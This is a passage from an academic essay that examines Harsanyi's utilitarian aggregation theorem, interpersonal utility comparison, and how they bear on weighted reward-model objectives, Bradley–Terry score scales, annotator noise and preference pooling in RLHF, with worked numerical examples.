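Harsanyi reached equal weights by a separate argument, which he first published in 1953. It imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group and who adopts Ben's preferences when imagining being Ben. If this observer satisfies the expected utility axioms, the equal chances make the value of an outcome for Ann and Ben half the value of being Ann in it plus half the value of being Ben in it. But the observer must still put Ann's and Ben's utilities on one scale, because neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's settle whether it is better to be Ann with coffee or Ben with coffee. If the observer values being Ann with water at 0 and with coffee at 1, and being Ben with water at 0.2 and with coffee at 0.6, then moving from water to coffee is worth 1 in Ann's place and 0.4 in Ben's. When each person's utility is rescaled so that water is 0 and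 coffee is 1, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.2, although the chances are equal. The argument gives a good reason to count people equally once we can compare their gains, but it needs those comparisons as an input.

### Does utility measure welfare?

Even if Ann's and Ben's units were comparable, the sum might not be a sum of welfare. Sen made this objection in 1976, and the economist John Weymark later formalized it. As Karni and Weymark explain, expected utility theory starts from a ranking of gambles, and VNM utility is only one way to represent that ranking. Any increasing function of it, such as its cube, gives the same ranking. The VNM version is convenient because we can calculate a gamble's value by averaging, but that doesn't make it a measure of how well someone's life goes.

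Suppose welfare is a real quantity and everyone's VNM utility is its square root. One policy gives Ann and Ben a welfare of 4 each, and another gives Ann 9 and Ben 0. Total welfare is 8 under the first policy and 9 under the second, so a utilitarian chooses the second. Total VNM utility is 4 under the first and 3 under the second, so Harsanyi's observer, with equal weights, chooses the first. This observer is in effect a prioritarian, someone who holds that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off.

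The same square root also determines Ann's attitude to risk in her own life. She prefers a guaranteed welfare of 4, with a utility of 2, to an even chance of 9 or 0, with an expected utility of 1.5, although the gamble has the higher expected welfare of 4.5. When utility depends on welfare in the same way for everyone, the observer's attitude to inequality has to match people's attitude to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard this connection as an important result of the theorem in its own right.

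Getting from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism requires the further assumption that utility increases linearly with welfare. This follows from Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis is hard to believe at first because it implies that a decent life is no better for someone than a gamble with equal chances of a life with twice the welfare and a life with none.

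### Replies to the objection

The philosopher John Broome reads the theorem as being about goodness instead of preference, so that u_i represents how good things are for person i and u_0 how good they are overall. On this reading, the premises already assume that interpersonal comparison is possible. A complete ranking of overall good must rank (coffee, water) against (water, coffee), which requires weighing Ann's good against Ben's. Mongin, who discusses the argument, thinks this doesn't make the theorem circular, because the premises assume only that some comparison is possible, and the theorem then derives that the comparison must take the form of a weighted sum. His main difference from Broome is that he thinks premises other than completeness could also hide the assumption.

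Broome also answers the worry about amounts of welfare. He suggests that we may have no clear idea of what it means for one gain to be twice another until we choose a measure, and that Bernoulli's hypothesis could serve as the definition. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi similarly, arguing that words such as "well-being" have not referred to one precise quantity. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice as big" could refer to height, volume or the area of a face. If welfare is like this, VNM utility cannot differ from the true amount of welfare, as the objection says it might, because there is no true amount.

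Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds. There are also rival measures. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in a better one. Another old proposal takes the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as the unit, so a more sensitive person gains more from the same increase in income. These measures need their own assumptions, but so does Bernoulli's hypothesis.

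A definition of this kind fixes the ratios between gains within one life. It doesn't make one of Ann's units equal to one of Ben's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close that gap with a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If Ann at level s and Ben at level t is as good as Ann at t and Ben at s, then

a_1 [u_1(s) − u_1(t)] = a_2 [u_2(s) − u_2(t)]

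so the move from t to s counts equally whichever of them makes it. But the principle applies only if we can already recognise when Ann and Ben are at the same level. It derives the comparison of gains from level comparability, a judgement about who is better off that the sum itself doesn't need.

Other economists look for the comparison in the observer's choices. Karni and Weymark attribute this approach to Ken Binmore and to Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities are each measured from 0 to 1, and moving from one gamble to another raises Ann's by 0.2, lowers Ben's by 0.6 and affects nobody else. If the observer is indifferent between the gambles, then 0.2a_1 = 0.6a_2, so Ann's weight is three times Ben's. In 1955, Harsanyi similarly compared the observer to a rational gambler who must act as if every event had a probability, even without enough evidence to calculate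 one.

The method recovers an exchange rate between Ann and Ben, but only for the chosen scales. If we triple Ann's utilities, the same indifference gives equal weights. Karni and Weymark therefore insist that the choice of scales needs its own argument. The exchange rate also has two possible explanations. The observer may believe that Ann gains three times as much welfare as Ben from each unit of utility, or may care more about Ann while believing that their gains are equal. Both observers would make the same choices, but we would call the first impartial and the second biased.

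Mongin concludes that only a normative claim can connect VNM utility to the strength of preference that a utilitarian adds up. The connection doesn't follow from logic, and the experimental evidence he cites mostly goes against it, since people's VNM utilities don't match the strengths of preference that experimenters measure in other ways. Weymark himself relies on such a claim in his article with Karni. They give everyone's utility the same range, a rule known as relative utilitarianism, and defend it as an ethical decision to treat people as if they had equal capacities for welfare. This seems the most candid of the replies. It requires whoever sets the exchange rate between Ann and Ben to defend it, though it gives no way to discover the rate.

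### Weights outside expected utility theory

Mononen shows that the unit problem is peculiar to the weighted sum. He keeps Harsanyi's assumption that each person satisfies the expected utility axioms but relaxes it for the observer, who now has a whole set A of possible weights and evaluates each option by the least favourable ones:

W(x) = min over a in A of Σ_i a_i u_i(x)

If A contains a single list of weights, this is Harsanyi's sum. If A contains every list of non-negative weights that add up to one, W is the utility of the worst-off person, as in the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls. One of Mononen's examples mixes the two rules. For Ann and Ben with equal shares of each, it is

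W = 0.5 · min(u_1, u_2) + 0.5 · (u_1 + u_2)/2

Whoever has the lower utility gets a weight of 0.75, and the other gets 0.25. When Ann is worse off, this observer would accept Ben losing up to three units so that Ann gains one. When Ben is worse off, the rate reverses. We can therefore find the outcomes at which the observer regards the two as equally well off by looking for where the rate changes. If an analyst multiplied Ben's utilities by 10, the formula would put that change in the wrong place, and adjusting the weights could not correct it. The ranking therefore fixes the weights, and it fixes the utilities up to a shared zero and unit.

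Mononen proves that, if people's preferences vary enough, this works exactly when every redistribution from one person to another would change W in some situation. A weighted sum does not meet this condition. With equal weights, for example, taking one unit from Ann and giving one to Ben never changes the total. In the mixed rule, any share above zero for the worst-off person makes the weights identifiable.

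A drawback of this solution is that the observer has to violate independence in some choices that involve a trade-off between people. Some will see that as an advantage, since it allows Diamond's preference for the coin toss. Mononen proves the result only for rules of this form and leaves open whether it extends to others. The comparisons it recovers are also the observer's own judgments, which could be wrong about how well off Ann and Ben are.

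## Whether weighted objectives meet Harsanyi's premises

Harsanyi's coefficients are weights on people because the utilities in his theorem are people's. The proof doesn't require the utilities to belong to anyone, so one could argue that a weighted sum of reward models is another instance of the theorem.

### The theorem without people

Given a prompt, a language model produces each possible response with some probability, so it amounts to a gamble over responses. Each reward model r_k ranks such gambles by expected score, so its ranking satisfies the four expected utility axioms. Suppose the developer's own ranking satisfies them too, and the developer is indifferent between two language models whenever their expected scores are equal on every objective. The theorem then applies with objectives in place of people, and the developer must be maximising Σ_k w_k r_k.

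This is the best case for the Harsanyi reading, and the mathematics is sound. But a weighted sum can arise from even weaker assumptions. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a machine that acts for several principals (people or organisations) and can choose at random between policies before it starts. This mixing makes the set of achievable results convex, so a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, as with trade-offs between objectives. The proof uses only geometry and would work equally well for the cost and duration of a journey, so we cannot tell from a weighted sum whether its terms represent people.

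The training objective violates independence because of its KL penalty. Independence requires indifference between two equally good options and any mixture of them. But if two responses have equal scores and each starts with a probability of 50%, always producing the same one gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, while leaving both at 50% gives none, so training favours the mixture. A developer can avoid this problem by treating the penalty as a precaution against errors in the scores and applying Harsanyi's theorem to the rewards alone.

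Harsanyi's own proof also assumes, roughly, that any combination of individual outcomes is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he made this assumption explicit only in 1992. They think it is unobjectionable in ethics, which can consider merely imaginable situations. It is more doubtful for objectives. We can imagine Ann with coffee and Ben with water, but it is hard to imagine a response that gives complete, working instructions for a bomb and is also perfectly harmless. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but the weights they produce may not be unique.

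### Scores from choices, utilities from gambles

A reward score is a VNM utility only if it matches someone's preferences between gambles. Suppose Ann judges answers to a medical question, and we give a good answer a utility of 1 and a rude one a utility of 0. A third answer recommends a lethal dose. We find its utility by asking what risk of it she would accept for a chance at the good answer. If she is indifferent between getting the rude answer for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of the good answer and a 1% chance of the lethal one, the lethal answer has a utility of −99, since 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−99) = 0.

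Annotators are never asked what risks they would accept. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) sets out the usual assumption that an annotator has a hidden utility for each response, which random noise shifts at each comparison, and picks the response that comes out higher. The gap between two scores then reflects how reliably the annotator chooses between them. Say Ann picks the good answer over the rude one 73% of the time and the rude one over the lethal one 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry scores are 1, 0 and about −4.6. A language model that maximises the expected score would accept up to about an 18% risk of giving the lethal answer for the chance to give the good answer instead of the rude one, even if Ann would accept only 1%. If she never made a mistake, the fitted gaps would grow without limit, and they still wouldn't measure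 her attitude to risk.

A developer can still treat the scores as VNM utilities, and does so by training on expected reward. The attitude to risk is then one the developer has adopted by default, not the annotators' own. Sen and Weymark doubted that VNM utility measures welfare, but with reward models it is also doubtful that the scores measure VNM utility in the first place.

When many annotators contribute to one reward model, they may have no consistent ranking as a group. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses where the pool prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with a probability of two thirds. This can happen even if each annotator is consistent, as when one ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1 and another 3, 1, 2. To match each pooled preference, the model would need a score gap of about 0.69, but gaps around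 a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same score.

The fitted scores are transitive because they are numbers. The network partly determines whether the conflict shows up. If its features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the pool looks evenly split between that pair and the second response, and the cycle disappears. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce the error from treating different responses as the same, but can expose more cycles that no score fits. In their experiments on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

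### Unanimity among objectives

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say the Pareto condition expresses ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on how things are for individuals. Harsanyi wanted to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Harmlessness looks rather like one of those impersonal values when it is a separate term in the objective.

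If Ann and Ben both prefer X and the observer picks Y, they can both complain, and no one else in the group has gained anything. A developer who picks Y when X scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness harms neither objective, because a quality of text has no interests. The developer may also have a good reason, since X might be insulting, or it might be a bad response that scores well because of a flaw in the reward models. Applying the Pareto condition to objectives therefore assumes that the list of objectives is complete and that the scores are reliable. This is much riskier than applying it to people, because u_i covers everything that person i cares about, while a list of reward models covers only what the developer thought to measure.

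Satisfying the condition for objectives doesn't guarantee it for people either. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how a powerful AI should combine human preferences, warns that any system that doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may make a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) A weighted sum of objectives can lead to such a choice. Suppose Ann's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are 0.6 and 0.4, Ben's are 0.5 and 0.5, and the developer's are 0.1 and 0.9. Response X scores 3 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, while response Y scores 0 and 2. Ann values X at 1.8 and Y at 0.8, and Ben values them at 1.5 and 1. Both prefer X, but the developer's sum is 0.3 for X and 1.8 for Y, so the system chooses Y.

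A commenter on the same post describes another way for this to happen. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, and Bob values them at 100 and 150, so both would rather cure breast cancer. Someone then counts Alice's values double for breast cancer and Bob's double for prostate cancer, because those are the diseases that mostly affect them. The weighted totals are 210 for prostate cancer and 180 for breast cancer, the reverse of what both prefer. Separate reward models carry the same risk. If Ann supplies most of the harmlessness comparisons and Ben most of the helpfulness comparisons, each has more influence on one objective than on the other. Harsanyi's sum instead gives each person a single weight that covers everything.

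### People who disagree about the facts

The gambles in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem have known probabilities. The theorem can fail when people have their own beliefs about what will happen. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied this problem using Leonard Savage's theory, which derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only possible group rankings are dictatorships. Under Strong Pareto, no group ranking is possible unless, as Mongin explains in a later article, everyone has the same probabilities or the same utilities. Dropping the technical restrictions allows some exceptions.

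Critch and Russell use an example about cake to show what goes wrong. Two people, again called Ann and Ben, own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Ben is 90% sure it will be green. Suppose they tell the robot to give Ann the whole cake if it is red and Ben the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 · 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting the cake equally.

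No fixed weights produce this result. If Ann's weight is between one third and two thirds, sharing has the highest weighted sum, and both expect 20. Outside that range, one of them gets the whole cake whatever its colour. At exactly one third or two thirds, options tie and the robot could choose between them according to the colour, but the person with the lower weight still expects at most 20.

The weights have to change after the robot sees the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine later observes. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Ann everything is now worth 13.5, and sharing is worth 10. If Ann and Ben had held the same beliefs, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor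 and their ratio would have stayed the same, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) point out in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that this calculation is the same as Bayes' rule. The robot acts as though it were learning whose beliefs are right.

It isn't obvious that a group should want this. Ann and Ben agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and they can't both be right. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than they would get from sharing. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity, and some would weaken the Pareto condition to exclude it. In the comments on the forum post on CEV, its author similarly suggests applying the condition to what people would want if they knew the probability estimates of a sufficiently capable AI, which could be better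 than anyone else's. This restores fixed weights, but it overrules people's actual beliefs.

Helpfulness and harmlessness have no beliefs, so differences in belief can't arise between objectives, and a developer who uses one set of probabilities trivially meets the premise. Annotators can still differ in their beliefs. Two of them may agree about how terrible an overdose is, while one thinks that one in a thousand people who ask about painkillers is at risk and the other thinks one in ten. They may then choose different responses as the more harmful, and the reward model learns from both choices without separating their values from their forecasts. The two kinds of weight also differ in how evidence should affect them. Ann might reasonably negotiate for more influence if her predictions come true, but it makes no sense to raise the coefficient on harmlessness for that reason, because harmlessness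 makes no predictions.

### One decision-maker with several criteria

Multi-attribute utility theory offers a more natural account of objective weights. It deals with a single decision-maker who cares about several criteria, such as the price, size and location of a flat. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote its standard text, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, cites that book for what it calls the most common model in multi-objective decision analysis:

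U = Σ_k w_k v_k

Here v_k measures performance on criterion k, for instance from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and the weights sum to one. The formula has the same form as Harsanyi's but a different justification. Only the decision-maker has preferences, and these satisfy the expected utility axioms. Additive independence replaces the Pareto condition. It requires the decision-maker's preference between two gambles to depend only on the probabilities for each criterion taken separately.

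We can compare the two conditions using the pair of coin tosses from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose one toss gives an answer that is both accurate and readable or one that is neither. The other gives an answer that is accurate but unreadable or one that is readable but wrong. Both tosses give a 50% chance of accuracy and a 50% chance of readability, so additive independence requires the decision-maker to be indifferent between them. Harsanyi could derive the corresponding indifference because neither Ann nor Ben preferred one toss to the other. Accuracy and readability have no preferences, so the indifference here depends on whether the decision-maker cares how the two are combined.

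Often the answer will be yes, because an accurate answer that nobody can follow is of little use, and neither is a clear mistake. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced a weaker condition, under which preferences between gambles on one criterion don't depend on the level at which the other is held fixed. If this is true of each criterion, the formula for two of them is

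U = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + (1 − w_1 − w_2) v_1 v_2

The additive form is the special case in which the weights sum to one. If each weight is instead 0.2, an answer with only one of the two qualities is worth 0.2 and an answer with both is worth 1. The first toss, which yields both qualities or neither, then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the second, which yields exactly one, has 0.2. A developer who finds this ranking plausible should reject the weighted sum, even though no one is treated unfairly. Egalitarians who reject the same step in Harsanyi's proof do so because of how Ann fares compared with Ben.

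In this theory, a weight expresses a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as how much a decision-maker must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. In a weighted sum of rewards, a gain of w_1/w_2 points of r_2 offsets a loss of one point of r_1. This rate is the decision-maker's, and people affected by the decision can influence it without having weights of their own. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, gives the example of a father choosing a toaster. His wife and children are stakeholders and help decide which features matter, but the criteria are things like even toasting and the risk of burns. The manual treats widely different value judgements among contributors as a largely social problem, to be worked out in discussion.

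This fits the usual practice in RLHF much better than Harsanyi's theorem does. A company that changes its weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 has changed its own trade-off. Users may object that its priorities are bad, or that they had no say in them, but the new weights don't by themselves make one user count for more than another.

### Swing weights

A rate of exchange needs units, which in this theory usually come from the range of the available options. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for UK government analysts, uses the example of buying a family car. Safety shouldn't have much weight in the choice if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, even though most parents would say that safety is very important. The guide therefore warns analysts not to derive weights from importance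 alone.

It recommends swing weights instead. On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. Participants then choose the criterion whose swing from worst to best matters most and give it a weight of 100. If another swing matters half as much, its weight is 50. Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose a developer thinks one point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness, and so ranks models by r_1 + 2r_2, where r_1 is helpfulness and r_2 is harmlessness. In the first set of candidates, both scores run from 0 to 4. The full swing in helpfulness is worth 4 and the full swing in harmlessness is worth 8, so the swing weights are 1/3 and 2/3. After a round of safety training, the new candidates' harmlessness scores run only from 3 to 4, while helpfulness still runs from 0 to 4. The swings are now worth 4 and 2, so the weights become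 2/3 and 1/3. The weight on harmlessness has halved, although the developer still thinks one point of it is worth two points of helpfulness.

Keeping the old weights would lead to the wrong choice. P and Q are two models from the new set, and the last two columns show each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Helpfulness, r_1 | Harmlessness, r_2 | r_1 + 2r_2 | Rescaled, old weights (1/3, 2/3) | Rescaled, new weights (2/3, 1/3) |
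|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The developer prefers P, which also scores higher under the new weights. Q scores higher under the old weights because they count the one remaining point of harmlessness as if it were worth as much as the original four.

*Meta-Aligner*'s description of w_k as the "relative importance" of an objective is therefore incomplete without a range or a unit. People tend to overlook this. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which participants' direct ratings of importance didn't change with the range of outcomes. Swing weights did, but less than the theory requires. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematics still use importance alone. A user who sets a slider to 80% harmlessness is probably also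 using importance alone.

A person's weight shouldn't depend on how much the available models differ in value to that person. If all the models are almost equally good for Ann, she has little at stake in the choice, and a swing weight for her would be close to zero. That wouldn't show that she counts for less than Ben. If the units of utility are held fixed, her weight a_1 stays the same, and the small differences in her utility already give her little effect on the result.

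### A negative weight on verbosity

A developer who thinks a model's answers are too long might train a reward model r_3 to score verbosity and give it a coefficient of −0.2. Few people would find this strange. The developer could get the same result by scoring brevity as −r_3 and using a coefficient of 0.2. An objective can be labelled in either direction, so the sign of its coefficient has no moral significance.

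A coefficient of −0.2 on Ben, however, would count his gains as losses. Relabelling doesn't help, because −u_2 is the utility function of someone with the opposite preferences, who need not exist. We need Strong Pareto to rule out such a weight, as we saw with the observer who maximised u_1 − u_2. That condition forbids a serious wrong when applied to people, but when applied to objectives it mostly requires the developer to give each score the right sign.

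The case is harder if the verbosity scores come from people who like long answers. Suppose 30% of users are teachers who gain one unit of utility from each extra point of verbosity, and the other 70% lose one unit. If the units are comparable and everyone has the same positive weight, the coefficient on verbosity is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The teachers lose, but their preference counted in their favour, because without it the coefficient would have been −0.7. A developer could also have chosen −0.4 just to frustrate the teachers, and the configuration file would look the same.

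## What fixes the scale of a reward model

The example of the teachers assumed that a unit of utility means the same thing for everyone. Reward scores seem to have such a unit, because fitting them to comparisons fixes the size of a point. But that size depends on how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake.

### The zero and the unit

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction, and no amount of data can determine the constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so an answer about painkillers that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

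These constants don't change the model that training on a weighted sum produces, because if each r_k shifts by c_k, the total shifts by the same amount, Σ_k w_k c_k, for every response. They can change the result when a rule depends on the level of a score. Adding a constant to the safety scores in Llama 2 would change how often they fall below the cut-off of 0.15, and shifts can also change which group a max-min rule treats as worst off.

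Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. If we double them all, a gap of one point becomes two, and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. Comparisons can therefore tell the two scales apart. Let p be the probability that an annotator picks y over y′. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If someone picks the better answer 73% of the time, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. At 95% the gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and at 99% it is about 4.6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the best-fitting scores are unique apart from an added constant, provided every response beats every other at least once.

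A Bradley–Terry score thus has a definite unit, which a VNM utility lacks. The unit comes from the random noise in people's choices. If τ is the scale of that noise, Dong and colleagues write the probability of choosing y as a logistic function of

(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)) / τ

The noise scale τ is set to 1 for simplicity, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. One point of reward equals τ units of utility. If someone's utilities and noise were both ten times larger, they would make each choice with the same probability and get the same scores.

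### What a larger gap can reflect

Suppose Ann picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and Ben picks it 95% of the time. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each finds reward gaps of 1.0 and 2.9 between the answers. The difference between the answers may matter three times as much to Ben, or it may matter equally to both, with Ben reading more carefully and having a third of Ann's noise. Any combination of these explanations fits equally well, because choices depend only on u/τ, the ratio of utility to noise.

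Some comparisons are also easier to judge than others. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, and annotators choose the correct version 99% of the time. In another pair, one answer gives a slightly wrong dose of a drug, and annotators without medical training choose the right one 60% of the time. The reward gaps are 4.6 and 0.4. Training on these scores would penalize a model more than ten times as much for the spelling mistake as for the wrong dose.

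*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that affect human judgements. Any of them could change τ. Someone with more to lose may also read more closely. In that case u increases while τ falls, and the reward gap exaggerates the difference in stakes.

The same problem affects objectives. If annotators recognise a harmful response more reliably than an unhelpful one, the harmlessness scores will be further apart. Equal objective weights then give harmlessness more influence, even though nobody decided that it should.

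### Training choices that change the unit

A developer can change the unit without changing anything about the annotators. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several people's judgements of a pair to a single majority label before training. Suppose five annotators judge each pair independently and each picks the better answer 73% of the time. The majority then picks it about 87% of the time, so the fitted reward gap between the answers rises from 1.0 to 1.9. If each annotator is right 95% of the time, the gap rises from 2.9 to 6.8. A developer who used majority labels for harmlessness and single labels for helpfulness would at least double the effective weight on harmlessness for many pairs, even though w_k in the configuration file stayed the same.

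Penalties on large scores work in the other direction. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of Bradley–Terry training that penalizes squared rewards. For a single pair of responses, a penalty of 0.025 times the squared gap would reduce a gap of 2.9 to about 1.8 and a gap of 1.0 to about 0.8. Ben's gap would then be a little over twice Ann's instead of three times.

The length of training matters most where annotators almost always agree, because the gap between fitted scores can keep growing until training stops or a penalty limits it. The choice of responses to compare can matter too. When annotators disagree, adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, because the fit is a compromise between pairs and the copies change how often each kind of pair appears.

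An interpersonal comparison that changes with the length of training is hard to defend as a judgement about people. None of these changes has to be a mistake, though. A penalty can make a reward model more reliable, and majority labels can remove careless errors.

### Just noticeable differences

Economists proposed a similar unit long before anyone trained a reward model. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth treated the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. If Ann can distinguish ten steps between her worst and best outcomes and Ben can distinguish thirty, the move from worst to best counts three times as much for Ben. Yew-Kwang Ng defended a version of this idea in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa later derived a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to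 the smallest difference, δ_i, that he or she can notice:

a_i ∝ 1/δ_i

This addresses the problem that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 also multiplies δ_2 by 10, so his contribution to the sum doesn't change.

Ng's defence starts from a principle about majorities. For two people, it implies that if Ann notices an improvement and Ben notices no difference, the group should prefer the change. If a change raises Ann's utility by just over one noticeable step and lowers Ben's by just under one, Ann prefers it and Ben can't tell, so the group should accept it. The same argument applies with their roles exchanged. One of Ann's steps must therefore count roughly as much as one of Ben's, and the argument doesn't require anyone to judge which of them feels more.

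The principle is questionable because many losses that Ben can't notice individually could add up to one he would mind a great deal. A more serious objection is that people who notice finer differences don't necessarily care more about them. A copy editor might notice twenty degrees of polish in answers to a medical question. A patient might notice only three degrees of clarity, but the difference between the lowest and the highest could determine whether he takes his medicine safely. Counting noticeable steps would still give the editor a range of 20 and the patient a range of 3.

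Fitting a separate reward model to each person and adding the scores comes close to Edgeworth's proposal, with τ_i in place of δ_i. Psychologists often call a difference noticeable if a person detects it 75% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, so one point of reward is a little less than one noticeable difference.

The defence is weaker for reward models because the limits of perception are only one source of an annotator's noise. If Ben works late and his noise doubles, his reward gaps halve, although he has as much at stake as he did in the morning. Annotators also often judge answers on behalf of other people, and a difference they fail to notice could still affect the person who asked the question.

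### One model for a mixed population

Fitting a separate model to each person enlarges the scores of people who choose consistently. Developers more often fit one model to everyone's comparisons, and this has almost the opposite effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe each person's preferences by a list of numbers b_i, which gives the value that person i places on each feature of a response. They want to recover the average of these lists, and cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to aim for an average. (They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities describe definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's describe gambles.)

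Their first proposition assumes that the differences in features between compared responses follow a normal distribution. Standard Bradley–Terry training then recovers a list proportional to

Σ_i c_i b_i, where c_i is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the pairs

Here p_i is the probability that person i picks the first response. The value of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random, about 0.20 for someone who picks the first response 73% of the time, and about 0.05 for someone who picks it 95% of the time. People with strong preferences therefore get a smaller c_i.

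In Aouad and colleagues' formula, c_i shrinks at about the same rate as b_i grows, so the size of c_i b_i levels off above zero as a person's preferences become extremely strong. This contradicts their further conclusion that the fit ignores such people altogether. If a person's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, the size of c_i b_i is about 0.21. It is about 0.34 for a standard deviation of 3 and 0.39 for 10, and it never exceeds 0.40. The fit therefore resembles a vote, which counts once however strongly the voter feels. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 10 less than doubles a person's influence, whereas in a true average it would multiply that influence by ten.

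That can be enough to reverse the result. Let 70% of a population prefer response A to response B by 1 point and let 30% prefer B by 3 points. If everyone has the same amount of noise, the average advantage of A is

0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−3) = −0.2

so B has the higher average utility. The majority picks A with a probability of about 0.73 and the minority with a probability of about 0.05. A randomly chosen person therefore picks A with probability

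0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.047 ≈ 0.53

The pooled reward model scores A about 0.1 points higher, so training favours A. With a minority loss of 3 points, this reversal occurs whenever the majority is between about 66% and 75% of the population. If the loss were 30 points instead, the pooled probability would still be about 0.51.

Training a model for each group and weighting it by the group's size fixes this, giving the correct −0.2, only if the minority's larger scores reflect higher stakes. If the minority instead loses 1 unit of utility from A and chooses with a third of the majority's noise, everyone makes the same choices as before, but the true average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of A.

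| Advantage of A over B | Minority has three times the stakes | Minority has a third of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| True average utility | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Separate models, weighted by group size | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| One pooled model | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Using separate models leads to the right choice when the minority has more at stake, while using the pooled model does so when the minority is only more careful. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from them which method to use.

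### A different way of pooling

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual training loss with one that depends only on the order of the scores. Their sign estimator chooses scores that rank the chosen response first as often as possible, regardless of the size of the gap. They prove that it recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that every way of liking a response more than average is matched by an equally common way of liking it less. Under that condition, most choices go to the response with the higher average utility.

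The 70% and 30% example isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator also gets it wrong, because A still wins 53% of the choices. The method corrects one bias in pooling but doesn't detect a small minority with a lot to lose.

To test the sign estimator, the researchers simulated 200 people using profiles based on surveys of real Americans. They gave each profile to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these probabilities they calculated a utility function for each simulated person, and they treated the average of these functions as the true one to recover. With 200,000 comparisons, standard training produced a list of feature values that was 63° away from the true average, where 0° is a perfect match in direction and 90° is no relation. The sign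 estimator reduced the error to 41°. The share of pairs that the fitted model ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%.

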